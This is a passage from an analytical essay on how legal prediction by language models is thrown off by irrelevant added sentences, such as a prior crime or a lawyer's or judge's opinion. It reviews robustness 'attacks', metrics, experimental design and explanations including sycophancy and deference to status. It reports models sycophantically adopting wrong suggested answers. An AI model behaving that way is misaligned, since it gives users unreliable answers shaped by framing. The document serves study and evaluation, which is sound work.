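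Perturbations that name none of the four options are a useful contrast with those that do. One example is Hu and colleagues' remarks about the weather, which belong to the less disruptive minor-premise level. The line about murder does name a crime, but one that would seldom be among the four options.

Stronger evidence comes from *JUDICIOUS*, in which Dai and Lin also tested ChatGLM3 on Chinese charge prediction. They added details about the defendant's age, wealth, looks, gender or sexual orientation to 550 cases covering 11 charges. Some details were vivid, such as a poor defendant losing a home and crops in a flood, or a rich one taking several extravagant foreign trips a year. None of the details pointed to a charge. ChatGLM3's accuracy changed by no more than 3 percentage points, sometimes upwards, whereas it fell by 23.7 points in Hu and colleagues' example.

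The gap probably slightly overstates how much naming matters. For each charge, Dai and Lin used only 5 real cases and had language models write the other 45, which may have been easier than real ones. They also asked for the charge directly, with worked examples in the prompt but no list of similar charges. Although accuracy stayed stable, some answers had evidently changed in ways that cancelled out. When Dai and Lin sorted answers into the same charge, a lighter one, a heavier one or something else, ChatGLM3's agreement with its own earlier answers was 0.73 for defendants described as ugly, where 1 is perfect agreement.

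Lawyer-LLaMA, a specialist legal model, chose the right charge far less often when the text described the defendant as pretty. Its accuracy fell by 57 percentage points, while no other detail changed it by more than 2.4 points. The scoring groups lighter charges with unusable answers, so the model may have stopped giving proper answers rather than become lenient towards good-looking defendants. An irrelevant detail that names no charge can evidently cause a large drop in accuracy, but it did so in only one of the six models.

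*PromptRobust* found a similar pattern outside law. Attacks on single words reduced models' performance by 33% on average across 13 datasets. Attacks that added irrelevant material to the prompt, such as the random string "LKF0FZxMZ4", generally reduced it less, but their effects varied by task. One of them lowered performance by 2% on a reading-comprehension test and by 25% on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing.

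The best control would be a sentence that names the charge without connecting it to the defendant, such as "A poster in the shop warned customers about fraud" in the bracelet case. If this harmed predictions as much as "Zhao had previously committed fraud", the word "fraud" would explain most of the harm. If it did much less harm, the model would be drawing some inference from Zhao's record. The reworded question is the closest that Hu and colleagues' experiment comes to such a control, and LLaMA3's results on it suggest that the record had an effect beyond that of the word.

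### Where the sentence appears

Hu and colleagues also moved the added sentence to different places in the case. It harmed predictions most when it was at the start or the end.

They connect this to a well-known result about long prompts. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave models 10, 20 or 30 short documents, exactly one of which contained the answer to a question. Models answered best when that document came first or last. With 20 or 30 documents and the answer in the middle, GPT-3.5 could do worse than the 56.1% it scored with no documents at all. If models make most use of text at the beginning and end of a prompt, a misleading sentence would plausibly have most influence there too.

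The analogy is a little loose because Liu and colleagues studied long prompts and information that the model needed. The average LEVEN case has only about eight sentences, so a sentence in the middle has three or four others on each side, which seems too few to make a model overlook it.

Still, *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (2025) found a similar pattern in a fairly short prompt. Like the legal experiment, it tested how much one dissenting item could change a model's answer. The models read ten invented reviews of a film, nine positive and one negative. In all four model sizes tested, the negative review had more influence when it came first or last than when it came in the middle.

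More recent results support the effect at the end better than the effect at the start. In *EXCISE* (2026), a study of distracting sentences in medical questions, all nine models were least accurate when the distractor came last, by 4.1 to 10.5 percentage points compared with the first or middle position. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) distinguishes notes that favour a wrong answer without giving reasons from notes that argue for it. Notes without reasons did the most harm after the answer options, while notes with an argument did the most harm before the question. Hu and colleagues' opinion sentences give no reasons, so they resemble the first kind.

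The prior-crime sentence was normally added at the end of the facts, one of the two most harmful positions. It would probably have harmed the models' predictions less in the middle of a case. The danger is still realistic, because a criminal record often comes at the start of a real Chinese judgment, and Hu and colleagues found that position harmful too.

### Weak points in the design

Two rows in the paper's list of templates appear to be swapped. The row labelled "lawyer" gives a judge's opinion, and the row labelled "judge" gives a lawyer's. If the mistake is only in the list, the results are unaffected. If it was also in the experiment, the losses of 19.3% to 44.2% in the "judge" column came from a lawyer's opinion. The speaker was a legal professional either way, so the contrast with the pupil still holds. But the results can't be used to compare the lawyer with the judge, so the study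 isn't evidence that models defer to judges in particular.

Each attack also had a single wording. "A lawyer thought", "a lawyer insisted" and "a lawyer mentioned in passing" could have different effects, and the experiment cannot show how much of each loss came from the phrasing. This is a serious concern for comparisons between models. *Brittlebench* (2026) made superficial changes to the prompts of standard tests and compared the new model rankings with the original ones. When the prompts contained no worked examples, the correlation was 0.91 for a change to the spaces around punctuation but only 0.67 for a change to quotation marks. If such small changes can reorder models, GPT-3.5's apparent immunity to a prior crime may be partly due to the wording of the one Chinese sentence used to mention it.

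The paper doesn't report confidence intervals either. This hardly matters for losses as large as ChatGLM3's, because with 3,323 cases the margin of error on an accuracy score is less than 2 percentage points. But GPT-3.5 lost only 1.6% of its accuracy, which is 1.2 percentage points if it started at 0.75. If one answer in ten switched between right and wrong, in either direction, chance alone could produce a difference of about 1.1 points, so the loss isn't good evidence that the prior-crime sentence affected GPT-3.5.

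The prior-crime sentences also test only records meant to be irrelevant. In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) build on Hu and colleagues' design and include relevant records too. They class "prior unrelated behavior" as a change that should not affect the answer, and recidivism as one that can.

Perhaps the most important omission is that Hu and colleagues did not test correct opinions. Lawyers are often right about the charge, and the experiment could not show whether their opinions improve accuracy when they are. Suppose a model scores 0.73 unaided, 0.50 with a wrong opinion and 0.90 with a right one. The first two figures are close to ChatGLM3's, and the third is invented. If *q* is the share of opinions that are right, the model's accuracy with opinions is 0.90*q* + 0.50(1 − *q*), which exceeds 0.73 if lawyers are right more than about 58% of the time.

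It would still be a poor adjudicator, but the possibility affects how the losses should be interpreted. They measure how much a model relies on the added sentence when that sentence is false, but they cannot show whether the reliance would be harmful in ordinary cases. Tests with correct opinions would also show whether models follow opinions in general or only make mistakes when something contradicts their first answer.

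### Do the results show that models do not reason by legal logic?

Hu and colleagues wanted to find out whether language models reason deductively about law or respond to words and patterns. They infer from the losses that the models may not be using logic. A model that worked only from the legal rule and the facts would give the same answer after an irrelevant sentence was added. The models often gave a different one, so in those cases something else must have affected the answer.

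That conclusion is sound if the added sentence is irrelevant, as it nearly always is with these templates. But it is modest, because it leaves open whether the model reasoned about the elements of the crime and then followed the lawyer's opinion, or never considered the elements at all. These are very different failings, but the final choice among four options looks the same in both cases.

The inference also needs a comparison with people. Hu and colleagues say that legal experts "tend to overlook these mistakes and make judgments based on logic", but they did not test this by having lawyers answer the altered questions. If lawyers' answers also shifted when they read a colleague's opinion, most people would still say that lawyers can reason but are open to influence, and the same might be true of some of the models.

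Neither high accuracy on the original cases nor stable answers on the altered ones would be enough to establish legal reasoning. Xiao and colleagues trained a simple program on CAIL2018 that weighs how often words occur and has no representation of legal rules. It named the right charge in 94.0% of test cases, partly because a few common crimes dominate the data. Its predictions might hardly change when one sentence is added to a long description, so it could look robust without reasoning. The lookalike options in Hu and colleagues' questions do make it harder to succeed by matching words, which is a strength of their design.

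*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) used a more direct test. It replaced the legal authority that a question was about and checked whether the verdicts of six fairly small models changed to match. They did so only 31.0% to 58.6% of the time. This supports Hu and colleagues' suspicion better than their own attacks do, because a model that applied the rule should respond when the rule changes. However, the questions included cases from the European Court of Human Rights, so the result may not apply to choosing between theft and fraud in China.

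Hu and colleagues' results most strongly support the practical conclusion that a user of these models could not assume a correct answer about Zhao would stay correct once the file mentioned an earlier fraud or someone's opinion of the charge. Even a pupil's opinion reduced every model's accuracy by at least a twelfth.

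## How can a test tell an error from a justified change of answer?

A fall in accuracy is a net figure, so it can be small even when an added sentence has changed many answers. Suppose a model names the charge in 1,000 cases, first without and then with an added sentence that should make no difference. It gets 700 right the first time. With the sentence, 100 of those answers become wrong and 60 of the other 300 become right.

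| | Right with the sentence | Wrong with the sentence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| Wrong at first | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 660 | 340 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls from 0.70 to 0.66, so the performance drop ratio is only 1 − 0.66/0.70, or 5.7%, but the model lost 14.3% of its correct answers (100 of 700). At least 16% of all its answers changed, and the share could be as high as 40%, because the model may have moved from one wrong charge to another in any of the 240 cases it got wrong both times.

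### Counting the changes

The measures below separate these changes. The last row assumes that 90 of the 100 newly wrong answers give the charge named in the added sentence.

| Measure | What it counts | Out of | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Answers that changed | All cases | At least 160/1,000 = 16% |
| Attack success rate | Right answers that turned wrong | Cases right at first | 100/700 = 14.3% |
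| Retention of correct answers | Answers right both times | All cases | 600/1,000 = 60% |
| Correction rate | Wrong answers that turned right | Cases wrong at first | 60/300 = 20% |
| Flips towards the named charge | Right answers that became the named charge | Cases right at first | 90/700 = 12.9% |

The flip rate is the only measure that a researcher can calculate without knowing the right answers, but a model can lower its flip rate by making the same mistake every time. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) studied models whose answers change when the options appear in a different order. One remedy, which combines a model's answers under two orders, reduced the changes and raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, but it also raised the share of questions with a consistently wrong answer by 6.2 points.

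*Are You Sure?* (2023) challenged models' answers to see whether they would change them, and already separated right from wrong first answers. Its figure for wrong first answers includes changes from one wrong answer to another. The correction rate in the table excludes these changes, as does the "corrective channel" in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026).

Chen and colleagues define both the attack success rate and the retention measure. The two don't add up to 100%, because the attack success rate is a share of the cases that were right at first, while the retention measure is a share of all cases. The attack success rate is also unreliable when few answers were right at first. It was 100% in one test of LexGuard, Chen and colleagues' own legal reasoning system, but LexGuard had initially got only 3 of the 36 cases right. Under the attack, it got those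 3 wrong and corrected its answer to one of the other 33.

Changes of answer towards the named charge are the best evidence that the content of the sentence mattered. In *VisualTrust*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used this measure to test 11 models on videos with false captions. On average, 42.8% of the answers that were right without a caption changed to the answer that the false caption supported, and only 0.6% changed to another wrong answer, a pattern that distraction alone would not produce.

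In a legal test, the charge named in the added sentence is often the most likely mistake, so the model would sometimes wrongly choose it even without that sentence. The researcher therefore needs to know how often the model's answers to the same cases change to that charge when nothing names it. Zhu and colleagues ran a similar check with true captions and found that almost no right answers changed to the wrong answer they were tracking. Hu and colleagues published only accuracy figures, which are not enough to calculate any of the measures in the table.

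### Shifts that leave the answer unchanged

A sentence can also make another charge almost as probable as the model's answer without changing that answer. If the probability of theft falls from 0.60 to 0.45 and that of fraud rises from 0.20 to 0.40, the model still answers "theft" and no measure in the table records a change.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports a large shift of this kind in Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option. Jev had to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. Describing the same outcomes as losses instead of gains raised the average probability Jev gave to the gamble by 34 percentage points, but Jev still chose the gamble in only 3% of its responses.

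The simplest measure is the change in the probability of the named charge, here 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, also measure the change in entropy,

H = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where *p* is the probability of each option. Entropy is low when one option has most of the probability, so a fall means that the model has become more confident. But it gives no indication of which option the model favours. A model that moves from 90% theft to 90% fraud, with the other charges unchanged, has the same entropy as before.

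Mammen and colleagues calculated the probabilities from the scores that each model gave to the answer letters. When a company doesn't reveal those scores, a researcher can ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears.

### When a forecaster should follow the lawyer

Some of the changes that these measures record may be reasonable. Suppose a model is forecasting the charge and gives theft a probability of 0.6, fraud 0.2 and two other charges 0.1 each. It then learns that a lawyer thinks the charge is fraud. This lawyer is right 85% of the time and spreads the errors evenly, so each of the three wrong charges has a 5% chance of being the one named. Bayes' rule gives

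P(fraud | lawyer says fraud) = (0.2 × 0.85) ÷ (0.2 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05) = 0.17 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 0.81.

The probability of theft falls to about 14%, so the forecaster should switch to fraud. If the charge turns out to be theft, an accuracy test will count the switch as an error, even though fraud was the best forecast available. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that a change should be judged by whether the information available at the time supported it. A change based on credible evidence can still lead to a wrong answer, and one based on an unsupported claim can happen to be right.

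The result depends heavily on how reliable the lawyer is. If the lawyer's errors are spread evenly over the other charges, fraud becomes more likely than theft once the lawyer is right more than half the time. If the lawyer mislabels thefts only as fraud, the threshold rises to 75%. The opinion of a pupil who guesses at random among the four charges should have no effect. The calculation assumes that the lawyer is equally reliable in easy and difficult cases, but a lawyer who is right 85% of the time overall may do much worse on cases where the model's prediction is uncertain.

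In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the opinion was always wrong. A forecaster who knew this would rule out the named charge, but the models had no way of knowing.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) offer a way to test such changes without knowing the right answer. They ask a model how likely an outcome is, how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome were true and if it were false, and how likely the outcome is given that evidence. They then check whether the last estimate follows from the others by Bayes' rule. In a similar test, the model could estimate how often a lawyer would say "fraud" in cases that are fraud and in cases that are not. This might even work for disputed charges, such as those in the QR code cases. But it would test only whether the model's estimates are consistent, so a model that greatly overestimated how reliable lawyers are could still pass.

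Atwell and colleagues also compare how much a model's prediction changes when an unnamed third party expects an outcome and when the user does. If "I think Zhao committed fraud" changes the prediction more than "someone thinks Zhao committed fraud", the extra change is a sign of sycophancy, unless the information available to the model suggests that the user knows more.

### Why an adjudicator may have to ignore the same opinion

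The 81% depends on the lawyer's record, which is neither part of the law on theft nor a fact about what happened in the jeweller's shop. An adjudicator cannot give that record as a reason for the charge, except in the special cases where somebody's view binds the court or calls for deference. Zhao could dispute a claim that the assistant gave up the bracelet, but could hardly answer the point that this lawyer is usually right. A judge who simply follows the lawyer also stops being an independent check, so the judgment repeats the lawyer's mistakes, and two people appear to have examined the case when only one has.

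Ignoring the opinion can make the adjudicator less accurate. If the figures in the example are sound, a model that sticks to theft will be right only about 14% of the time in cases like this one. This is one reason to recheck the facts after reading the opinion. If the recheck shows that the assistant did give up the bracelet, that fact justifies changing the answer to fraud. A probability of only 0.6 for theft also suggests that the description leaves something out or that the model has not applied the legal test properly.

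When the facts are clear, forecasting and adjudicating hardly conflict. If the model starts with 99% for theft and divides the rest equally among the other answers, the same lawyer's opinion raises fraud to only about 5%. Switching to fraud would then be a mistake in both tasks, which is another reason to test models on clear cases.

An experiment could separate forecasting a court's decision from applying the law by varying the lawyer's record. Shapira and colleagues told models that a source had been right on a stated percentage of earlier questions, and the models followed it more often as the percentage rose. A model should respond this way when forecasting a court's decision, but when applying the law it should give the same charge whether the lawyer has been right 30% or 95% of the time.

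### Changes that should alter the answer

A model that never changes its answer would do well on a test that contains only irrelevant sentences. Chen and colleagues therefore propose "legal-relevance-sensitive evaluation", which also includes changes that should alter the answer. Adding "Zhao had previously committed fraud" to the bracelet case is a label-preserving change, because the legally correct answer stays the same. Rewriting the facts so that the assistant believes a lie about payment and lets Zhao keep the bracelet is a label-changing change, because the correct answer becomes fraud instead of theft.

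Let *x* be the original case, τ(*x*) the altered case and *f* the model, so that *f*(*x*) is its answer. The symbol **1** equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false, and E takes the average over all pairs of cases. Chen and colleagues define invariance, for label-preserving changes, as

Inv(*f*) = E[**1**{*f*(*x*) = *f*(τ(*x*))}]

and alignment, for label-changing ones, as

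Align(*f*) = E[**1**{*f*(τ(*x*)) ≠ *f*(*x*)}].

A model that answers "theft" to everything scores 1 on invariance and 0 on alignment. Real models can have a milder form of this problem. Shapira and colleagues tested how often models adopted a suggested answer, which corrected a mistake in half of the questions. Claude Opus 5 looked much less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5 because it adopted 21% of users' suggestions, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. But it also adopted only 27% of suggestions from more credible sources, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 seems to resist users' suggestions partly because it tends to keep its original answer, whoever suggests a different one.

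The alignment formula has a gap, because it gives credit for any change. If the new facts make Zhao guilty of fraud and the model switches from theft to robbery, it gets full marks. It can also penalise a correct answer. A model that wrongly said "fraud" at first and says "fraud" again after the rewrite is now right, but scores 0 because its answer stayed the same. Chen and colleagues do state that the new answer should match the new label, and they report a separate measure of whether it does. A stricter score would require both answers to be right:

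E[**1**{*f*(*x*) = *y* and *f*(τ(*x*)) = *y*′}],

where *y* is the correct answer to the original case and *y*′ the correct answer to the altered one. In a label-preserving pair *y*′ is the same as *y*, so one formula covers both kinds of change. It also gives no credit for a wrong answer that stays wrong, which the invariance formula does.

Researchers also need to decide what the label is. Chen and colleagues ask for all the articles of the Criminal Law that apply, including general ones such as Article 65 on recidivism and Article 67 on voluntary surrender. If the file says that Zhao finished a prison sentence for fraud two years ago, Article 65 may also apply while the charge remains theft. That detail could change the label in their test but not in a test of charge prediction. One of their sample records makes three edits to a bribery case at once, and the expected result is the addition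 of Article 67. Single edits are easier to interpret, because a wrong answer to that case would not show which edit caused the error.

### Building a better experiment

The first step is to check that the added sentence is irrelevant. Several criminal lawyers should answer the original and altered cases separately, and the researchers should keep only the cases on which the lawyers agree. The wording of the question also needs checking. Zhu and colleagues rewrote questions that a caption could legitimately answer, for example by asking for "the price on the shelf tag" instead of "the price". The legal question could ask, "Applying the law to the facts, which crime did Zhao commit by leaving with the bracelet?" That wording rules out an earlier fraud as an answer and makes clear that the task is not to forecast a court's decision.

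The model should then answer several versions of each case.

| Version | Change to the bracelet case | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Original, asked again | None | Random variation |
| Neutral sentence | "A lawyer thought that Zhao looked tired." | The effect of adding a sentence and a lawyer |
| Bare mention | "A poster in the shop warned about fraud." | The effect of naming the charge |
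| Wrong opinion | "A lawyer thought that Zhao committed fraud." | The effect of a mistaken opinion |
| Correct opinion | "A lawyer thought that Zhao committed theft." | Whether the model also follows good advice |
| Prior crime | "Zhao had previously committed fraud." | The effect of an irrelevant record |
| Changed facts | The assistant lets Zhao keep the bracelet because of a lie | Whether the model responds to relevant facts |

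The added sentences should be about the same length. Hu and colleagues used a remark about a fine day as their neutral sentence. This was reasonable, though the remark was shorter than the opinions, and it changed no model's accuracy by as much as 2%. The neutral sentence in the table is a closer match because it still mentions the lawyer, has the same number of words, and leaves out only the charge.

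The bare mention matters because naming an answer can have a large effect. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark in which a user objects to a model's answer. Adding "I think the answer is" and a particular option to the objection raised the share of responses that matched that option by 14 to 50 percentage points. But the added sentence also endorses the option, which the poster about fraud does not do.

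Correct opinions, which Hu and colleagues left out, can have as large an effect as wrong ones. Mammen and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model, on law exam questions. It answered 46% correctly on its own, 98% when a "senior legal counsel" endorsed the right answer, and 6% when the counsel endorsed a wrong one. The model seems to copy the counsel's answer almost regardless of the question.

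A test should also try each sentence in several wordings and positions while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed, including the instructions on how to format the answer. Gupta and colleagues moved a formatting instruction from the user's objection to the original question and reworded it slightly. On the same 36 questions, one model then gave in to the objection 19 percentage points more often, and another gave in 8 points less often.

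Repeating the original question shows how many answers would have changed anyway. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, gave leading models of the time 500 difficult legal questions based on real cases. The models sometimes named different winners when asked an identical question again, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Ok and colleagues also found instability in three recent OpenAI models, which changed between 1.7% and 16.8% of their answers when asked general-knowledge questions twice.

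Even a fairly stable model can produce many flips by chance. If it answers "theft" 85% of the time and "fraud" 15% of the time, two separate answers to the same prompt will differ about a quarter of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) uses "flip rate" for the share of repeated answers that differ from the most common one, which is 15% here. Chance also inflates the attack success rate, because some of the initial right answers were lucky. If 50 of the 700 right answers in the opening example would have turned wrong when the prompt was simply repeated, the added sentence may account for only about half of the 100 losses.

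Always taking the model's most likely answer removes much of this noise but can hide a real effect. A model that changes its answer to match an opinion 20% of the time would appear never to do so. Gupta and colleagues took 20 answers to each version of each question and compared how often each answer appeared. More repeats don't make up for too little variety in the questions. When Imperatrice and colleagues gave Jev a familiar probability puzzle and an adapted version 500 times each, it got the familiar one right every time and the adapted one wrong every time.

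The analysis should compare the model's answers to two versions of the same case, as McNemar's test does. In the opening example, 160 answers moved between right and wrong. If the sentence had no net effect, about 80 should have moved each way, and a split as uneven as 100 to 60 would arise by chance only about once in 500 experiments. Treating the two sets of answers as coming from different cases would raise the calculated probability of such a drop to about 1 in 18. If the model answers each version several times, a researcher can calculate the share of "fraud" answers for each version and apply a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, as Gupta and colleagues did. This test ranks the differences by size and checks whether they tend in one direction. Different wordings of one case are not independent evidence, so the analysis should group them.

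A result that is not statistically significant does not show that the prior-crime sentence had no effect. Researchers can support a claim of no effect with an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a limit set in advance, such as 2 percentage points. GPT-3.5's 1.6% loss with the prior-crime sentence is a good candidate for this test because the published figures do not establish whether the sentence affected the model's predictions.

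## Why would a quoted opinion or an earlier crime change a model's answer?

At least five explanations are plausible, and several could be true at once. The simplest is that mentioning a charge makes the model more likely to give it as the answer, whatever the sentence says about it. Language models learn to continue text, and a word that has just appeared is more likely than usual to appear again.

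Training on court judgments could also teach a model to expect fraud after reading about an earlier fraud, because judgments often give a defendant's record before the new charge and people tend to repeat the same kind of offence. A model might also treat everything in the prompt as relevant, as people do in conversation. Someone who asks about the bracelet and mentions that Zhao once committed fraud seems to be hinting that the fraud matters. The other two explanations apply only to opinions. The model may defer to the speaker's status (authority bias) or agree with any view that the prompt states (sycophancy in a broad sense).

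| Explanation | Prediction in Zhao's case | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | A poster about fraud does as much harm as a lawyer's opinion | The effect depends on who holds the opinion |
| Learned link between records and charges | Zhao's earlier fraud favours "fraud", but an earlier fraud by the assistant does not | Anyone's earlier fraud has the same effect |
| Assumed relevance | The sentence does less harm if the prompt says it got into the file by mistake | The warning makes no difference |
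| Deference to status | A judge's opinion does more than a pupil's | Rank makes no difference |
| Agreement with stated views | Any opinion favours the charge it names, the user's own opinion most of all | An opinion does no more than the poster |

Hu and colleagues reworded the question to name a wrong charge without giving anyone's opinion, and their result suggests that naming a charge accounts for part of the effect. To separate the other explanations, an experiment has to keep the named charge fixed and change something else.

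### The speaker's rank

Mammen and colleagues varied the speaker's title. They tested 11 openly available models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on questions in algebra, medicine and law, taking the law questions from the English part of LEXam, a collection of law exams. Each question came in nine versions: one with no opinion, four that each had a speaker of a different rank endorse the right answer, and four in which the same speakers endorsed a wrong one. Like the opinion sentences about Zhao, the added line gave no reasons. It said only that the speaker "thinks the answer is" a particular option.

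The table shows the effect on Gemma 3 12B, which got 46% of the law questions right unaided. A fall in entropy means the model became more confident.

| Speaker | Accuracy, right answer endorsed | Accuracy, wrong answer endorsed | Change in entropy, wrong answer endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate law student | 74.4% | 31.3% | −0.009 |
| Third-year law student | 85.1% | 20.6% | −0.084 |
| Law clerk | 83.3% | 24.5% | −0.059 |
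| Senior legal counsel | 98.2% | 6.3% | −0.237 |

A wrong answer from the senior counsel lowered accuracy by 39.7 percentage points, and one from the undergraduate lowered it by 14.7. Naming an answer in the prompt cannot explain that gap, because the wording was otherwise the same. Deference to high status can't be the whole explanation either, because the undergraduate's opinion also had a substantial effect.

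This model's law results are better evidence for a difference between the top and bottom ranks than for each step in the clear hierarchy that Mammen and colleagues describe. The clerk's endorsement influenced the model slightly less than the third-year student's, whether the endorsed answer was right or wrong. This may be because "clerk" suggests an office worker more than a trained lawyer.

The medical questions provide more striking evidence that naming an answer doesn't fully explain the effect of a quoted opinion, because support for the right answer sometimes lowered accuracy. On the medical exam questions in MedQA, a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 54.3% unaided. Its accuracy fell by 12.7 points when a first-year medical student endorsed the right answer, but rose by 38.1 points when a board-certified physician did. Gemma 3 12B also lost 9.2 points when the student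 endorsed the right answer. The models may have treated a beginner's support as a reason to doubt an answer.

The speaker's rank also affected the models' confidence. When the senior counsel was wrong, Gemma gave wrong answers to almost 94% of the law questions and its entropy fell, so the lower entropy must largely reflect greater confidence in wrong answers. The small DeepSeek model became more confident only when the physician endorsed a wrong answer, and less confident when any of the three lower-ranking medical speakers did. A user who relied on low confidence as a warning would therefore miss many of the errors that a senior speaker caused.

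These results show that the models are sensitive to status. That could be reasonable in a forecaster, but an outsider's rank doesn't change the correct answer to an exam question.

Four of the 11 models were reasoning models, which normally write out their reasoning before they answer. Mammen and colleagues instead read each answer from the scores that the model gave to the option letters before it had written anything. The results therefore describe a reasoning model's immediate leaning, which it might have corrected or strengthened by working through the question. This means the experiment does not test their conclusion that reasoning models are about as susceptible as the others despite their "extended chain-of-thought processes".

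The method also seems to have worked badly for some models. Without an opinion, four models scored between 22.9% and 27.0% on the law questions, about what guessing among four options would give. One of them, Microsoft's Phi-4, gained 21.3 points when the undergraduate endorsed a *wrong* answer. A wrong opinion contains no useful information about the law, so the extra line may have made it clearer that the model should reply with a letter. For models like this one, it is safer to compare the scores for different ranks with each other than with the score without an opinion.

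### An "expertise" direction inside the model

Mammen and colleagues also looked for a representation of expertise inside the models. As a model processes text, each layer produces activations, which are long lists of numbers that later layers use. The researchers wrote correct answers in different styles to about 30 questions from each field. One answer explained the legal term *mens rea* as "the requisite mental state or criminal intent" needed for liability. Another casually called it a fancy term for doing wrong on purpose. No answer mentioned its author's rank.

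For each layer *ℓ*, they calculated the difference

*v*(*ℓ*) = average activation for expert-style answers − average activation for beginner-style answers.

They then subtracted *v* from the activations while the models answered new questions in which an expert endorsed a wrong answer. Their chart shows results for MedMCQA, another set of medical questions, with a physician endorsing the wrong answer. Subtracting *v* moved accuracy back towards what it was without the endorsement. Adding *v* instead made low-ranking speakers more persuasive. The method worked best in roughly the middle third of the layers.

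A direction that the researchers derived only from writing style changed how much a job title influenced the models, so the models probably represent expert prose and expert status in related ways. This is good evidence that the effect involves more than a reaction to particular words such as "physician".

What the direction represents is less clear, because expert and beginner answers also differ in vocabulary and formality. Mammen and colleagues report no comparison with an unrelated direction of the same size, which would show whether any disturbance of that size makes a model less responsive to the added line. They also don't report what subtracting *v* did when the expert was right. If it also removed the benefit of good advice, that would support their explanation but make steering a less attractive remedy.

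### Naming an answer without giving an opinion

Research on anchoring tests the effect of naming an option more cleanly, because an anchor can appear in a prompt without anyone endorsing it. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) gave four models 100 factual questions with nine numerical options each. Before each question, they added a sentence about a slot machine that had stopped on one of the listed numbers. The control version replaced the number with a string of Xs. As in the legal experiment, the added sentence singled out an option already on the list.

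They measured the competition between the two answers as

*m* = score of the correct option − score of the option named by the slot machine.

The model converts these raw scores into probabilities, and a fall of 0.69 in *m* halves the odds of the correct option against the named one. On average *m* fell in all four models, whether the number was low or high. The smallest average fall was 0.12, in a Llama model, and the largest was 7.10, in a Qwen model trained to follow instructions. A number from a slot machine has no authority, isn't anyone's opinion and is irrelevant to the question. Naming an option can therefore be enough to shift a model towards it, though the size of the effect varies greatly between models.

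Numbers are an imperfect stand-in for charges, because an anchor can pull a numerical estimate part of the way towards it, but no charge lies halfway between theft and fraud. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the legal case. It covers models that grade or classify other text. One of its tests used categories that people had already assigned. When the prompt included a wrong label as the result of an earlier evaluation, 10.18% of correct answers changed to that label. The earlier label also prevented 48% of the corrections that the models would otherwise have made.

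However, the prompt presented the previous verdict as a genuine evaluation, not just as a possible answer, so the models could have treated it as relevant or deferred to whoever made it. In a separate test with numerical scores, GPT-4.1's answers shifted sharply when an earlier low score appeared, but changing that score to another low one made much less difference. The model seems to have reacted more to the earlier rejection of the work than to the particular number. The sentence "A judge thought that Zhao committed fraud" could have a similar effect if a model reads it as an earlier decision in the case.

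Owusu and Feldman (2026) found that more confident models were less susceptible to anchors (irrelevant numbers), whether or not their answers were right. If the same holds for charges, added sentences should affect the answer most when the model already gives two charges almost equal probability. Confusable charges are chosen to create that situation. A model may also keep its answer because it is confident, even if that answer is wrong.

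### Does it matter whether the anchor looks relevant?

An earlier conviction or a lawyer's opinion seems relevant to a legal question, but an anchor can also be unrelated to the question. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models with both kinds in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*. In 60 questions, the model first had to say whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number, for example whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords. In the other 40, the prompt only mentioned an unrelated number, such as the result on a slot machine.

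OpenAI's GPT-4o showed clear anchoring on 36.7% of the questions with a related number and 12.8% of those with an unrelated one. For the reasoning model Qwen3-235B, the figures were 33.3% and 5.0%. Unrelated numbers anchored the smallest models more often than related ones did. For a Llama model with one billion parameters, the figures were 47.7% with a related number and 67.5% with an unrelated one. Larger models may have learned to discount obviously irrelevant numbers while still giving weight to plausible ones. This would fit the idea that models treat a sentence as relevant unless its content shows otherwise.

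The comparison has weaknesses because Huang and colleagues used different thresholds for the two kinds of anchoring, and the related questions also made the model choose "higher" or "lower" before estimating. A better test would keep the anchor the same and change only its apparent relevance. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tests recent models this way, describing the same number either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable source. AnchorBench, a 2026 test by Borjigin and colleagues, also separates plausible from irrelevant anchors, according to Jhang.

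Jhang measures the pull of each kind of anchor by comparing the estimates after a high and a low number:

anchoring index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] ÷ [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)].

An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and 1 means that the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors did. The index for the reliable source minus the index for the random one measures the effect of the source. This index can't be calculated for criminal charges because they aren't numbers, but a legal test could compare how often the model answers "fraud" after reading that an investigator entered "fraud" on a form and after reading that a software fault entered it at random. If both versions had the same effect, the model's assumptions about relevance would not explain much of it.

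### Where in the model does the effect arise?

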